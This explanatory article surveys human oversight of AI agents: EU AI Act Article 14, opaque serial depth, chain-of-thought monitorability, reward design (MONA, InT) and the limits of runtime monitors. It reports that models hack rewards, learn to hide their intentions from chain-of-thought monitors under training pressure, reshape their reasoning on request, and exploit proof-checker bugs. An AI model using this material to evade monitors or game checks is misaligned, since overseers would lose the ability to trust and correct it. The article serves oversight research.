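Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

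- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it "comes to a halt in a safe state"

This list largely overlaps with the first three conditions of Sterz and colleagues, but it doesn't directly address the overseer's intentions. It also requires overseers only to be aware of automation bias, which is much weaker than requiring them to be able to resist it. Anthropic's testers might all have known about the bias and still approved the dangerous commands.

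To bring the invoice agent to a safe state, a stop button would also have to cancel any payments already in the bank's queue, which may not always be possible.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Anthropic argues against any general rule that people must approve every action, because such a rule would slow work without necessarily making it safer. It has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, but its testers' results support the argument.

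As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their starting date as December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that European safety law already regulates. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless of design changes.

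The invoice agent is probably not a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a list of examples, says that software for assessing companies' claims for reimbursement falls outside the category of public benefits because the claims don't come from individuals. Paying a supplier's invoice is even less like deciding whether someone gets unemployment benefits. If the company used the same agent to decide who gets benefits, adding a human approver would not exempt it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines.

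## Computation that bypasses the visible steps, and the effect of training

A clerk, a monitor or a rule can respond only to what the invoice agent writes or does. How much the agent can work out without writing anything depends on its architecture, and its training largely determines how much of its other reasoning it writes down and how accurately.

### How much a model can compute without writing

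A network performs a vast number of operations in one forward pass, but most of them run in parallel. Serial depth limits how much reasoning it can do without writing anything down. This is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the result of the one before. Adding eight invoice amounts takes seven additions, but a machine that can add many pairs at once can finish in three rounds, so the sum has a serial depth of three.

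*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through anything a person can read. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, information can get from the last layer back to the first only as a written token. If people can read the tokens, then no unreadable chain is longer than one forward pass.

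The exact depth is the minimum over all circuits of reasonable size that compute the same function. Finding that minimum is probably infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. The bound for the largest model, where T is the number of tokens in the text, is

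11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

Doubling the size of the invoice agent's inbox would therefore add only 20 operations to its longest unwritten chain of reasoning.

Other architectures allow much longer chains because they pass hidden states, the network's internal lists of numbers, from one stage to the next without turning them into text:

| Architecture | What it passes on unwritten | Longest unwritten chain |
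|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Nothing from the last layer back to the first | One forward pass |
| Recurrent layers | A hidden state, from each token to the next | Grows in proportion to the length of the text |
| Looped transformer | A hidden state, through the same layers again | One loop times the number of loops |
| Latent reasoning | A hidden state, in place of a written thought | One forward pass times the number of thoughts |
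| Opaque memory | Stored hidden states that later runs can read | No fixed limit |

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for the standard transformer, using a slightly different way of counting operations:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of values that represent each token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 60 layers, 4,096 values per token and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 · (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. If the same model replaced 1,000 written thoughts with hidden states, its depth would be about 4.9 million. By this count, no openly available model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly in recent years.

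These figures depend on which intermediate results count as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole passage at once and revises it over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's opaque serial depth at 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret the intermediate results, but only 1.1 times if they can.

Sheffield and colleagues settle such questions with a rule that developers can apply before training begins. An intermediate output counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and if developers have not added new symbols or hidden values to it or changed the model to treat it as another kind of data. Under this rule, text still counts as readable even if later training garbles it. The measure stays the same when a developer trains a model to do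 several written steps in a single forward pass, so it shows how much unwritten reasoning the model has room for rather than how much it does.

### Which tasks force a model to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, calls the readable chain of thought a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. The main reason it gives for optimism is the argument from architecture, that a transformer must put some of its reasoning into text to solve sufficiently hard tasks. Complexity theory gives this some support. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits of reasonable size cannot solve certain planning problems, so a model should struggle to do much planning in one forward pass.

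The argument does not say where the line between easy and hard tasks lies, so researchers also have to measure what models actually write.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of tests in which one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The monitor may be asked whether a hint changed the answer, which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a programming task. The score is the share of true cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

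Before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in monitorability. At most lengths of reasoning, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The main reason is that Astra tends to write shorter chains that leave out what the monitor needs, and sometimes writes almost nothing. The gap was smaller for longer chains.

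On some tasks, the gap remained even then. In one set of health questions, the researchers' change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a plausible justification that looked independent of the change, so a monitor had little to detect. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a related result from another benchmark, in which monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an extra condition shaped the reasoning before it.

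Astra can also do much more with its reasoning switched off. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. More tasks therefore count as easy, and the monitor has less to read on them. This does not refute Korbak and colleagues, since OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text.

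OpenAI's tests of controllability provide similar evidence. They measure how well a model follows instructions about its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. OpenAI wants a low score, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

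The cause is uncertain. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed to the fall in monitorability. OpenAI's chief scientist says Astra is less than twice as deep as GPT-4, but OpenAI's more recent models may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as they were. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain the rise in controllability, which happened especially during reinforcement learning. This is compatible with Sheffield and colleagues' view, which is about monitorability.

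Unwritten reasoning also occurs outside OpenAI's models. Transformer's news article *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used tools for interpreting a model's internal values on Claude Mythos Preview. In about 29% of transcripts from behavioral tests, the tools indicated that the model suspected it was being tested, although it had written nothing about this. A monitor that read only the text would have missed a possible reason for the model's good behavior.

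### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

In the most common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, developers reward only the final answer. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, explain why this gives poor guidance about individual steps. The model makes n attempts at a problem, and attempt i receives a reward rᵢ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then strengthens or weakens every step of that attempt according to

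Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/n) Σ rⱼ

If two of eight attempts succeed, every step in those two gets a value of +0.75 and every step in the other six gets −0.25. If an invoice run failed because one of its ten steps misread an amount, training would therefore make all ten steps less likely, including the nine good ones. If all eight attempts fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing. At the start of training on Yang and colleagues' hard mathematics problems, every attempt failed in more than 80% of the groups.

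Rewarding each step gives more precise guidance, and OpenAI's early work on mathematics found that it produced better results. But somebody has to judge the steps, and process reward models, which can also score steps while a system runs, are expensive to build. Yang and colleagues note that one series of these models required about three million sample solutions, and that researchers still disagree about what a step's reward should measure.

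Rewarding correct arithmetic is also different from penalizing suspicious thoughts. Suppose developers reward the invoice agent for avoiding supplier complaints, so that paying a forged invoice earns 1 and holding it earns 0.5. They then add a penalty of 1 whenever the agent writes that an invoice looks forged but pays it anyway. (These numbers are invented.)

| What the agent does | Reward for the result alone | Reward with the penalty |
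|---|---|---|
| Holds the invoice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pays, and writes that it looks forged | 1 | 0 |
| Pays, and writes nothing about the forgery | 1 | 1 |

Both schemes teach the agent to pay the invoice, but only the penalty teaches it to do so without writing down the thought. The penalty would work as intended if the agent had to write down the thought before it could pay. Such penalties are therefore riskier when an agent can do more without writing.

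In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found this pattern in reasoning models. The models often stated their plans to cheat openly, in thoughts such as "Let's hack," and another language model could detect the cheating by reading them. When the researchers applied strong training pressure directly to the chain of thought, models could learn to hide their intentions while still misbehaving, which removed the evidence the monitoring model relied on.

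### Pressure that reaches the reasoning indirectly

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) shows that training can make a model's chain of thought less informative even when developers take the precaution of leaving it unrewarded and showing graders only the output. A model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may also learn to write harmless-looking reasoning. The reward for a good output also strengthens the reasoning that came before it. If the invoice agent's payment notes look better whenever its reasoning does not mention a doubtful account, rewarding the notes will teach it to leave the account out of its reasoning too.

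Drori and colleagues tested two remedies. One uses separate models for the reasoning and the answer, and the other applies the penalty for a bad output only to the tokens of that output. Both reduce the pressure on the reasoning, but the reward for doing the task still affects it, which is necessary for the model to learn to reason.

OpenAI says it aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and is fairly confident that Astra was under no significant direct pressure from such grading. But developers have graded chains of thought by accident. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had done this with several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. Anthropic graded them in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview.

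OpenAI's analysis found no clear reduction in monitorability from its accidents, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. The accidents were therefore probably not very harmful, but they show that a policy against grading thoughts needs checks that the training software follows it.

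The Astra results are more worrying in one respect, because controllability rose without any known direct pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it does not specify the limit in the system card. It is looking for ways to reverse the rise in controllability and exploring alternatives such as monitoring a model's internal values.

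Developers could also train for monitorability itself, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sets out an objective and a training procedure for this. Such training, too, puts pressure on the chain of thought, so the model might learn to satisfy one monitor without becoming more open. To check for this, developers would need to test the model with monitors and questions not used in training.

### Rewarding foresight instead of consequences

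MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, changes how far into the future a reward can reach. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval." In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training signal for a step includes the rewards of later steps. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's judgment of the step at the time. Leaving out the discount that usually applies to later rewards, the two signals for step t are:

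ordinary: rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA: rₜ + aₜ

Here aₜ is the overseer's approval, which can take expected consequences into account. Suppose the invoice agent happens to archive some complaints unread, and the monthly complaint figure falls. Ordinary training would reinforce the archiving even if nobody understood why the figure had improved. Under MONA, the later figure doesn't affect the reward for that step, so archiving complaints earns a reward only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

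In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training rewarded both steps when the code passed, so the model learned to write easy tests that even incorrect code could pass. With MONA, the reward for the tests came from another model's evaluation of them, and passing them rewarded only the code. This removed the incentive to write easy tests, and nobody had to detect the trick.

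The drawback is that the agent also can't learn good plans from their results. If asking the print shop for a cleaner scan takes a day but prevents disputes for months, an agent in ordinary training could learn this by trial and error. MONA would reinforce the request only if the overseer saw its value in advance.

### Objections to supervising the process

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examined an earlier version of this idea, "process-based" supervision, as the writer Holden Karnofsky had described it. Byrnes at first suspected that people reading the AI's proposals could only hope, not ensure, that these described everything it was doing. The AI might think for hours before each proposal, and some of that thinking could be about something else.

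Over a long exchange, Karnofsky argued that safety in this version comes from never training the AI on what its actions cause in the world, rather than from seeing all the reasoning. Byrnes accepted that this solves a specific problem. If an AI gains money or influence by accident and this helps with its task, the training will not reinforce those gains.

Byrnes's remaining objection about safety is that an AI may acquire long-term goals anyway. To predict what an overseer will approve, it needs expectations about the future, and it may develop preferences about the future too. As long as those preferences help it propose steps that the overseer likes, training does not penalize them. Karnofsky was more hopeful that avoiding rewards for consequences would make substantial progress on safety, and suggested that goals might go wrong less often than under outcome-based training. Byrnes thought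 this might only show that outcome-based training was worse.

Byrnes also expected this kind of oversight to reduce performance greatly once AI systems become capable of major independent work. Suppose an AI designing an airplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to treat its steel. This may be exactly the right question, but an overseer who has not followed the design can't distinguish it from thousands of similar questions that would achieve nothing. The AI would then have no incentive to find the useful one. Longer audits and help from other AI systems would reduce the problem, but Byrnes doubted they would eliminate it.

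How serious this is depends on the job. An accountant can judge nearly every step of paying an invoice without having followed the whole run, so the invoice company would probably lose little, but a company that used an agent to design new products could lose a lot.

Byrnes would stop worrying about hidden plans if each step contained only a little opaque computation, as Ought's version of the idea intended, but doubted that such a system could do much useful work. Models that reason at length in readable text ease this dilemma because they can do a lot of work with little opaque computation between tokens, but only while the text remains informative.

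### Training on repaired steps

An overseer's corrections can also become training data, so that the model makes fewer mistakes in future runs. InT ("intervention training") does this for mathematics. After a model fails to solve a problem, the same model compares its attempt with a correct solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement, usually of fewer than 200 tokens. Comparing an attempt with a known solution is easier than solving the problem, so even a small model can often do it.

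Yang and colleagues tested these repairs on 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts. When the model continued from its own wrong step, 0.07% of the continuations succeeded, and it solved 29 problems at least once. Continuing from the repaired step raised these figures to 1.56% and 80 problems. When the model wrote repairs without access to a correct solution, the success rate was only 0.17%.

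The researchers then trained the model on the correct beginning of each attempt plus the repaired step, but not on what came after it. Including the continuation nearly halved the number of problems the model could solve, probably because it discouraged the model from exploring other solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning followed. On 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level mathematics questions, the results were:

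| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.7% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 23.5% |
| Imitating correct solutions, then reinforcement learning | 11.6% |
| InT, then reinforcement learning | 25.6% |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, and InT's additional gain was less than one problem out of 40. Across all four mathematics tests, InT averaged about three percentage points more than reinforcement learning alone. The comparison with imitating whole solutions is more striking. Those solutions were correct but unlike anything the model would have written, whereas a repaired attempt is mostly the model's own text. This resembles Macar and colleagues' finding that a single inserted sentence has more effect when the model could plausibly have written it.

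*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses even smaller corrections to train a model to follow instructions about how it reasons, such as reasoning in Chinese or without commas. An editing program finds the first violation and replaces as little as possible, on average fewer than two tokens. The model continues from there until the next violation, which the editor corrects in the same way. The main training signal comes only from the replaced tokens.

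The researchers compared several ways of training Qwen3-32B. "Fixed edits" come from the original model's mistakes, while "fresh edits" come from mistakes the model makes during training.

| Training | Obeyed familiar instructions | Obeyed new kinds of instruction | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitating the whole corrected text | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Imitating GPT-5's responses | 92% | 63% | 43% |
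| Reinforcement learning | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Fixed edits | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Fresh edits | 97% | 34% | 59% |

The second and fifth rows used the same corrected texts, so the difference between 40% and 87% comes from concentrating the training on the edits. Fresh edits worked best for familiar instructions but transferred much less well to new ones, perhaps because those edits mostly addressed the last few mistakes within the familiar categories.

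A model can follow an instruction to check its work without checking it well. In another experiment, Yakovleva and colleagues trained the model to draft a response, review it against a requirement and revise it if necessary. The model followed this procedure in 92% of its responses, but it detected and revised only 18% of the 631 first drafts that broke a requirement. Of those revisions, 62% succeeded, so the model repaired about one faulty draft in nine. An invoice agent with similar training might write "checked the account against the register" every time and still miss most of the wrong accounts.

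Training a model to follow instructions about its reasoning can also conflict with monitorability. Yakovleva and colleagues count it as a success when a model writes its reasoning in capital letters on request, while OpenAI treats much the same ability as a warning sign. A company may want its agent to follow the instruction "compare every new account with the register" while it reasons, but training it to do so might also make it better at following an instruction to leave the new account out.

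The content of the corrections matters for the same reason. If a clerk changes "looks forged, pay anyway" to "looks forged, hold the payment," the agent learns to make a different decision. If the clerk only deletes "looks forged," the agent learns to pay without mentioning the forgery, which is also what it might learn from a penalty on the thought.

### Pushing more reasoning into the text

One way to get more reasoning into text is to give a model less room to compute internally. Lanham suggested using fewer layers, but a small model needs many more tokens to do the same work, and some tasks, such as recalling a fact, gain little from written reasoning. Karthik, Liza and Mariia propose a model that chooses how many layers to use for each token. Their method adds small components that can end a forward pass early when the next token is easy to predict. The spare layers then can't prepare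 later parts of the answer unseen. A planned second stage of training would use the reward

R = R_task − λ · (average exit layer) − β · D

where D measures how far the model has moved from its original behavior. A larger λ puts more pressure on the model to stop early, and so to write down any intermediate results that it needs later.

In a first test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, a moderate setting ended the forward pass early for 47% of tokens. Most of these exits came in the later layers, so this saved only 6.4% of the layers. An automated judge rated the coherence of the text at 7.5 out of 10. The most aggressive setting saved 22.4% of the layers, but coherence fell to 1.1. These results came from the first stage of training, which teaches the model to imitate its original reasoning with fewer layers, so they don't show whether the method makes the model write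 down more of its reasoning. Karthik and colleagues have not yet tested whether monitors benefit.

The method would also leave the model's opaque serial depth unchanged, since that measures the longest possible chain and the model can still use every layer for any token. It would only make the model use its full depth less often. A developer who wants a firm limit has to set it in the architecture, by avoiding recurrent hidden states and latent reasoning.

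Sheffield and colleagues ask developers to track and publish the depth of their models, which would at least let outsiders see a large change. Developers could do this easily, because they can calculate a good bound on depth from the design before training. But publishing depth would not be enough by itself. Astra is reportedly less than twice as deep as GPT-4, yet a monitor can still learn less from its chains of thought than from its predecessor's.

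## What checking every step can guarantee about the whole

Even if people can read every step of a run and check each one without error, whether the run as a whole is acceptable still depends on what they check.

In the best case, there is a condition that holds before the run begins and that every permitted step preserves. The condition then holds after every step, however long the run is. Mathematicians call such a condition an invariant. For a condition I and a starting state s₀, the argument needs two facts:

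I(s₀) is true

if I(s) is true, then I(s′) is true, for every permitted step from s to s′

For the invoice agent, let A be the total of a supplier's approved invoices and P the total the company has paid that supplier. Both start at zero, so P ≤ A. Approving another invoice raises A, which preserves the condition. A payment of p raises P, so the software permits it only if P + p ≤ A. However many payments the agent makes, the company can't have paid the supplier more than it approved, even if nobody checks the run as a whole. The argument has to cover every kind of step, though. If a manager can withdraw approval from an invoice that the agent has already paid, A falls and P may exceed it.

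This is a much stronger guarantee than a monitor with a low error rate can provide, because a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long run. But it requires an exact check, and it covers only the condition itself, so a forged invoice that somebody approved still counts toward A like any other.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Proof assistants such as Lean check each step to maintain an invariant, which in Lean is that every theorem accepted so far follows from the axioms. The paper *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the system's design as a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks untrusted proofs. Whether the kernel accepts a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it or why, so people don't have to trust the author.

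Even very long AI-written proofs can be checked step by step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete proof of the theorem in 11 days, with about 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been leading a project to formalize the theorem, compiled and checked the proof. This took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's whole mathematics library.

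The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is longer still, at about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that wrote a Lean version of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments that the new proof had to resolve. The kernel checks all of the code, which would take a person about 12,000 hours to read at one line per second.

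People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although no proof of it would pass.

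A proof can also be valid at every step but prove a different statement from the one a reader expects. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of the theorems in its October 2026 collection, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The main theorem in one of these papers is Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily assume that it proved the main theorem.

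The definitions that give the classification theorem its meaning take up about 5,600 lines. In November 2026, Xena had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. Still, reading 5,600 lines is far less work than reading 43.1 million.

The kernel can also have bugs. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, reports that in July 2026 somebody published Lean code for a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. Both the kernel and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted it. The release notes from Lean (2026) explain that a bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. Nanoda did not have this bug, but a proof could exploit the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in Nanoda at the same time.

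Lean's developers fixed the kernel within days. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." Two checkers with unrelated bugs protect well against accidental mistakes, but less well against an author who searches for a proof that gets past both.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Few rules for an agent are as exact as the rules of logic. The invoice company might want four:

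- The agent makes no payment without approval.
- It eventually pays every approved invoice.
- It leaks no secrets.
- It misleads nobody.

In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a run step by step and can only stop it. Such a monitor sees just the run in front of it, so the rule has to judge each run separately. It can't see the future, so it must stop a run that has become unacceptable even if later steps could put things right, because the run might end before they happen. And it has to act after a finite number of steps, so every unacceptable run must become unacceptable at some particular moment. If P(r) means that run r is acceptable, the last two requirements are:

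if P(t) is false, then P(t followed by r) is false for every continuation r

if P(r) is false, then P(the first i steps of r) is false for some i

A rule that meets all these requirements is a safety property, which means every violation happens at an identifiable moment and later steps can't undo it. The approval rule is one, because an unapproved payment breaks the rule when it goes out, and nothing the agent does afterward changes that.

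The second rule is not a safety property. However long an invoice has gone unpaid, the agent could still pay it tomorrow, so there is never a time when a monitor should step in. Stopping the agent would only ensure that it never pays. Schneider gives a similar example from electronic commerce, in which a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except provide the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing.

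With a deadline of 30 days, the second rule becomes a safety property, because any violation then happens at a specific time, the end of the 30th day. A monitor that can only stop runs still can't enforce it, because the deadline passes even if the agent is stopped. Such a monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties, but not all of them.

Schneider's analysis also shows that several monitors running together enforce all their rules at once, so the company can write and check small rules separately. It can also replace a rule that is hard to check with a stricter one, though this blocks some acceptable runs. In the extreme case, a monitor that stopped the agent before its first step would satisfy the approval rule, but the agent couldn't pay any invoices.

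### Holding steps back and adding new ones

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress the agent's steps and insert its own. They call such a monitor an edit automaton. It responds to the agent as if a step had happened, but holds the step back until the whole sequence is acceptable. Databases treat transactions in much the same way.

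Suppose every payment needs a matching entry in the company's accounts, and the agent usually makes the payment first. A monitor that can only stop runs would have to block the payment, because the agent might never add the entry. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the entry arrives and then release both. If the agent stops before adding the entry, the payment never goes through.

This method works for a class of rules that Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. Under such a rule, a run that continues forever is acceptable exactly when it keeps reaching points where the run so far is acceptable. The method also requires that doing nothing is acceptable and that a program can check whether any finite run is acceptable.

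The rule that an agent must eventually pay every invoice doesn't belong to this class. Suppose each new invoice arrives before the agent pays the previous one. The agent pays every invoice, but one is always outstanding, so the monitor can never release the payments it is holding. Ligatti and colleagues prove this for a rule of the same form, that a program must eventually close every file or other resource it opens. An edit automaton can enforce that rule only if there is a single resource.

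The proof assumes that the monitor must leave acceptable runs unchanged. A company can relax that requirement and have ordinary software pay any approved invoice once it is 25 days old. That would achieve the rule's purpose in practice, as long as the account has money and the bank's systems are working.

Some steps can't be held back this way because they need a response from outside. A monitor can't read the cleaning firm's reply to an email before deciding whether to send the email. It also can't insert a payment if it doesn't have the bank's access codes.

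### Events that nobody in the company controls

In the 1980s the control theorists Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a general test for rules that depend on outside events. They divided events into those that a supervisor can prevent and those that it can't. The supervisor can enforce a rule only if no event outside its power can break it. This requirement, called controllability, is:

if t is permitted and an uncontrollable event u can happen next, then t followed by u must also be permitted

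Suppose the print shop has permission to collect money from the company's account by direct debit. The approval rule then fails the test, because the print shop can take an unapproved payment without the agent doing anything. The company has to act earlier, at a step it does control, by not granting that permission. A shield works the same way when it stops the agent from submitting a payment that the bank might lock before anyone can cancel it.

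Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's analysis by distinguishing steps that a monitor can prevent from steps it can only observe, which lets them determine which rules with time limits a monitor can enforce. The passing of time is also something a monitor can only observe, so it cannot enforce the 30-day deadline.

### Secrets and misleading statements

Whether the agent leaks a secret can depend on runs that never happened. Suppose the company is short of cash and wants to keep this from its suppliers. The agent pays the print shop on the due date. If it would have paid ten days earlier with more cash, anyone who knows this habit can infer the shortage from the date, but if it always pays on the due date, the date reveals nothing. The record of this run is the same in both cases, so no monitor that sees only this run can tell them apart, even if it can hold back or insert steps.

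A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file, so the monitor only has to record whether the program has read one. Under this rule, the invoice agent would lose access to email after opening the cash forecast. The company would also have to identify every way of sending a message, including the reference text on a bank transfer, which the recipient can read. CaMeL, the system that tracks where each value came from, also enforces a stricter rule.

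Misleading people is hard even to define in terms of steps, because it depends on what the reader already believes. "Your invoice is in our payment system" may be true of an invoice the company is disputing, but a supplier could easily take it to mean that the money is on its way. Schneider discusses the general problem of matching a formal rule to an informal requirement. The usual solution is to work out what the rule implies, or to test it on particular cases, and look for results nobody wanted. This can improve a rule about emails, but the monitor will still miss misleading statements that its writers did not think of.

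| Rule | A monitor that can only stop the agent | A monitor that can also hold back and insert steps | A practical substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment without approval | Can enforce it, if every payment passes through the monitor | Can enforce it on the same condition | None needed |
| Every approved invoice eventually paid | Can't enforce it | Can enforce it only if invoices never overlap | Software pays approved invoices after 25 days |
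| No secret leaked | Can't enforce it | Can't enforce it | No messages after opening a confidential file |
| Nobody misled | Has no exact rule to enforce | Has no exact rule to enforce | No email calls an invoice paid before the bank confirms it |

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Checking each step alone can miss harm that builds up over many steps. Suppose the company allows payments of up to $1,000 without approval, and a fraudster sends twelve invoices for $900 each. Every payment is under the limit, but they total $10,800.

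A monitor that remembers earlier payments can prevent this. Let S be the total that the agent has paid without approval so far. With a cap of $5,000, the monitor permits a payment of p only if

S + p ≤ 5,000

After five payments, S is $4,500. The sixth would raise S to $5,400, so the monitor blocks that payment. The cap is still a safety property, because we can identify the payment that would break it. Basin and colleagues also classify access rules that depend on earlier events as safety properties.

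The protection depends on what the monitor adds together. If the company runs two agents with separate totals, each can make five payments before its monitor stops it, and the fraudster gets $9,000. If the total resets every month, one agent can make five payments on January 31 and five more on February 1. A separate cap for each supplier would do nothing against a fraudster who uses twelve supplier names. The company has to anticipate these cases, because a monitor can't detect a buildup of something it doesn't count.

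### Whether understandable parts make an understandable whole

Running totals work for money because it is clear what to add up. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that, in general, understanding and approving the parts of a system may say little about the whole. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A person can understand transistors, how they combine into a processor, and how to write software for it.
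2. That person can also write and train a neural network from scratch, and so understands every part and how the parts connect.
3. The same person still doesn't understand what is going on inside the trained network. Connecting understandable parts in an understandable way therefore doesn't guarantee an understandable whole.
4. Transistors also have no goals and don't try to deceive anyone. But if a computer can run an AI agent that does, then harmless parts can make up a harmful whole.
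5. Dividing a task into steps that people can oversee therefore doesn't make the result safe by itself. A person could watch every logic gate in a computer, confirm that each did nothing suspicious, and do almost nothing to stop a malicious program.

Wentworth concludes that the more parts there are, the more of the difficulty lies in getting from the parts to the whole. He makes one partial exception, for parts that are well-intentioned agents capable enough to predict what the group will do and to coordinate. Such agents may keep the group safe because they want to. People in a large organization usually can't do this, and neither could a collection of limited agents that each handle one small task.

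The argument is convincing as a warning, since a single counterexample refutes a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that step-by-step checks always fail. Lean's kernel also checks tiny steps, and its checks do establish something about the whole proof, because each permitted step preserves exactly the property that people want the whole to have. Checking that a logic gate computes correctly, however, can't distinguish a malicious program from a harmless one, because the gate computes correctly in both.

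The invoice company should therefore consider what each check would imply about the whole run if it always passed. If no payment takes P above A, there is a limit on what the supplier receives. The company would learn almost nothing about where the money goes by confirming that every sentence in the agent's reasoning is clear and polite.

One commenter on the argument replied that people who favor dividing tasks into readable pieces expect others to choose readable combinations of those pieces, and don't expect every combination to be readable. As examples, the commenter noted that engineers build and maintain chip factories with billions of components and the Linux operating system, with its tens of millions of lines of code. The commenter saw the problem as mostly one of engineering, and worried more that unreadable systems with the same abilities might be much easier to build. Another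 commenter doubted that people understand these examples well enough, since knowing generally how a large system works doesn't provide a solid guarantee about what it will do.

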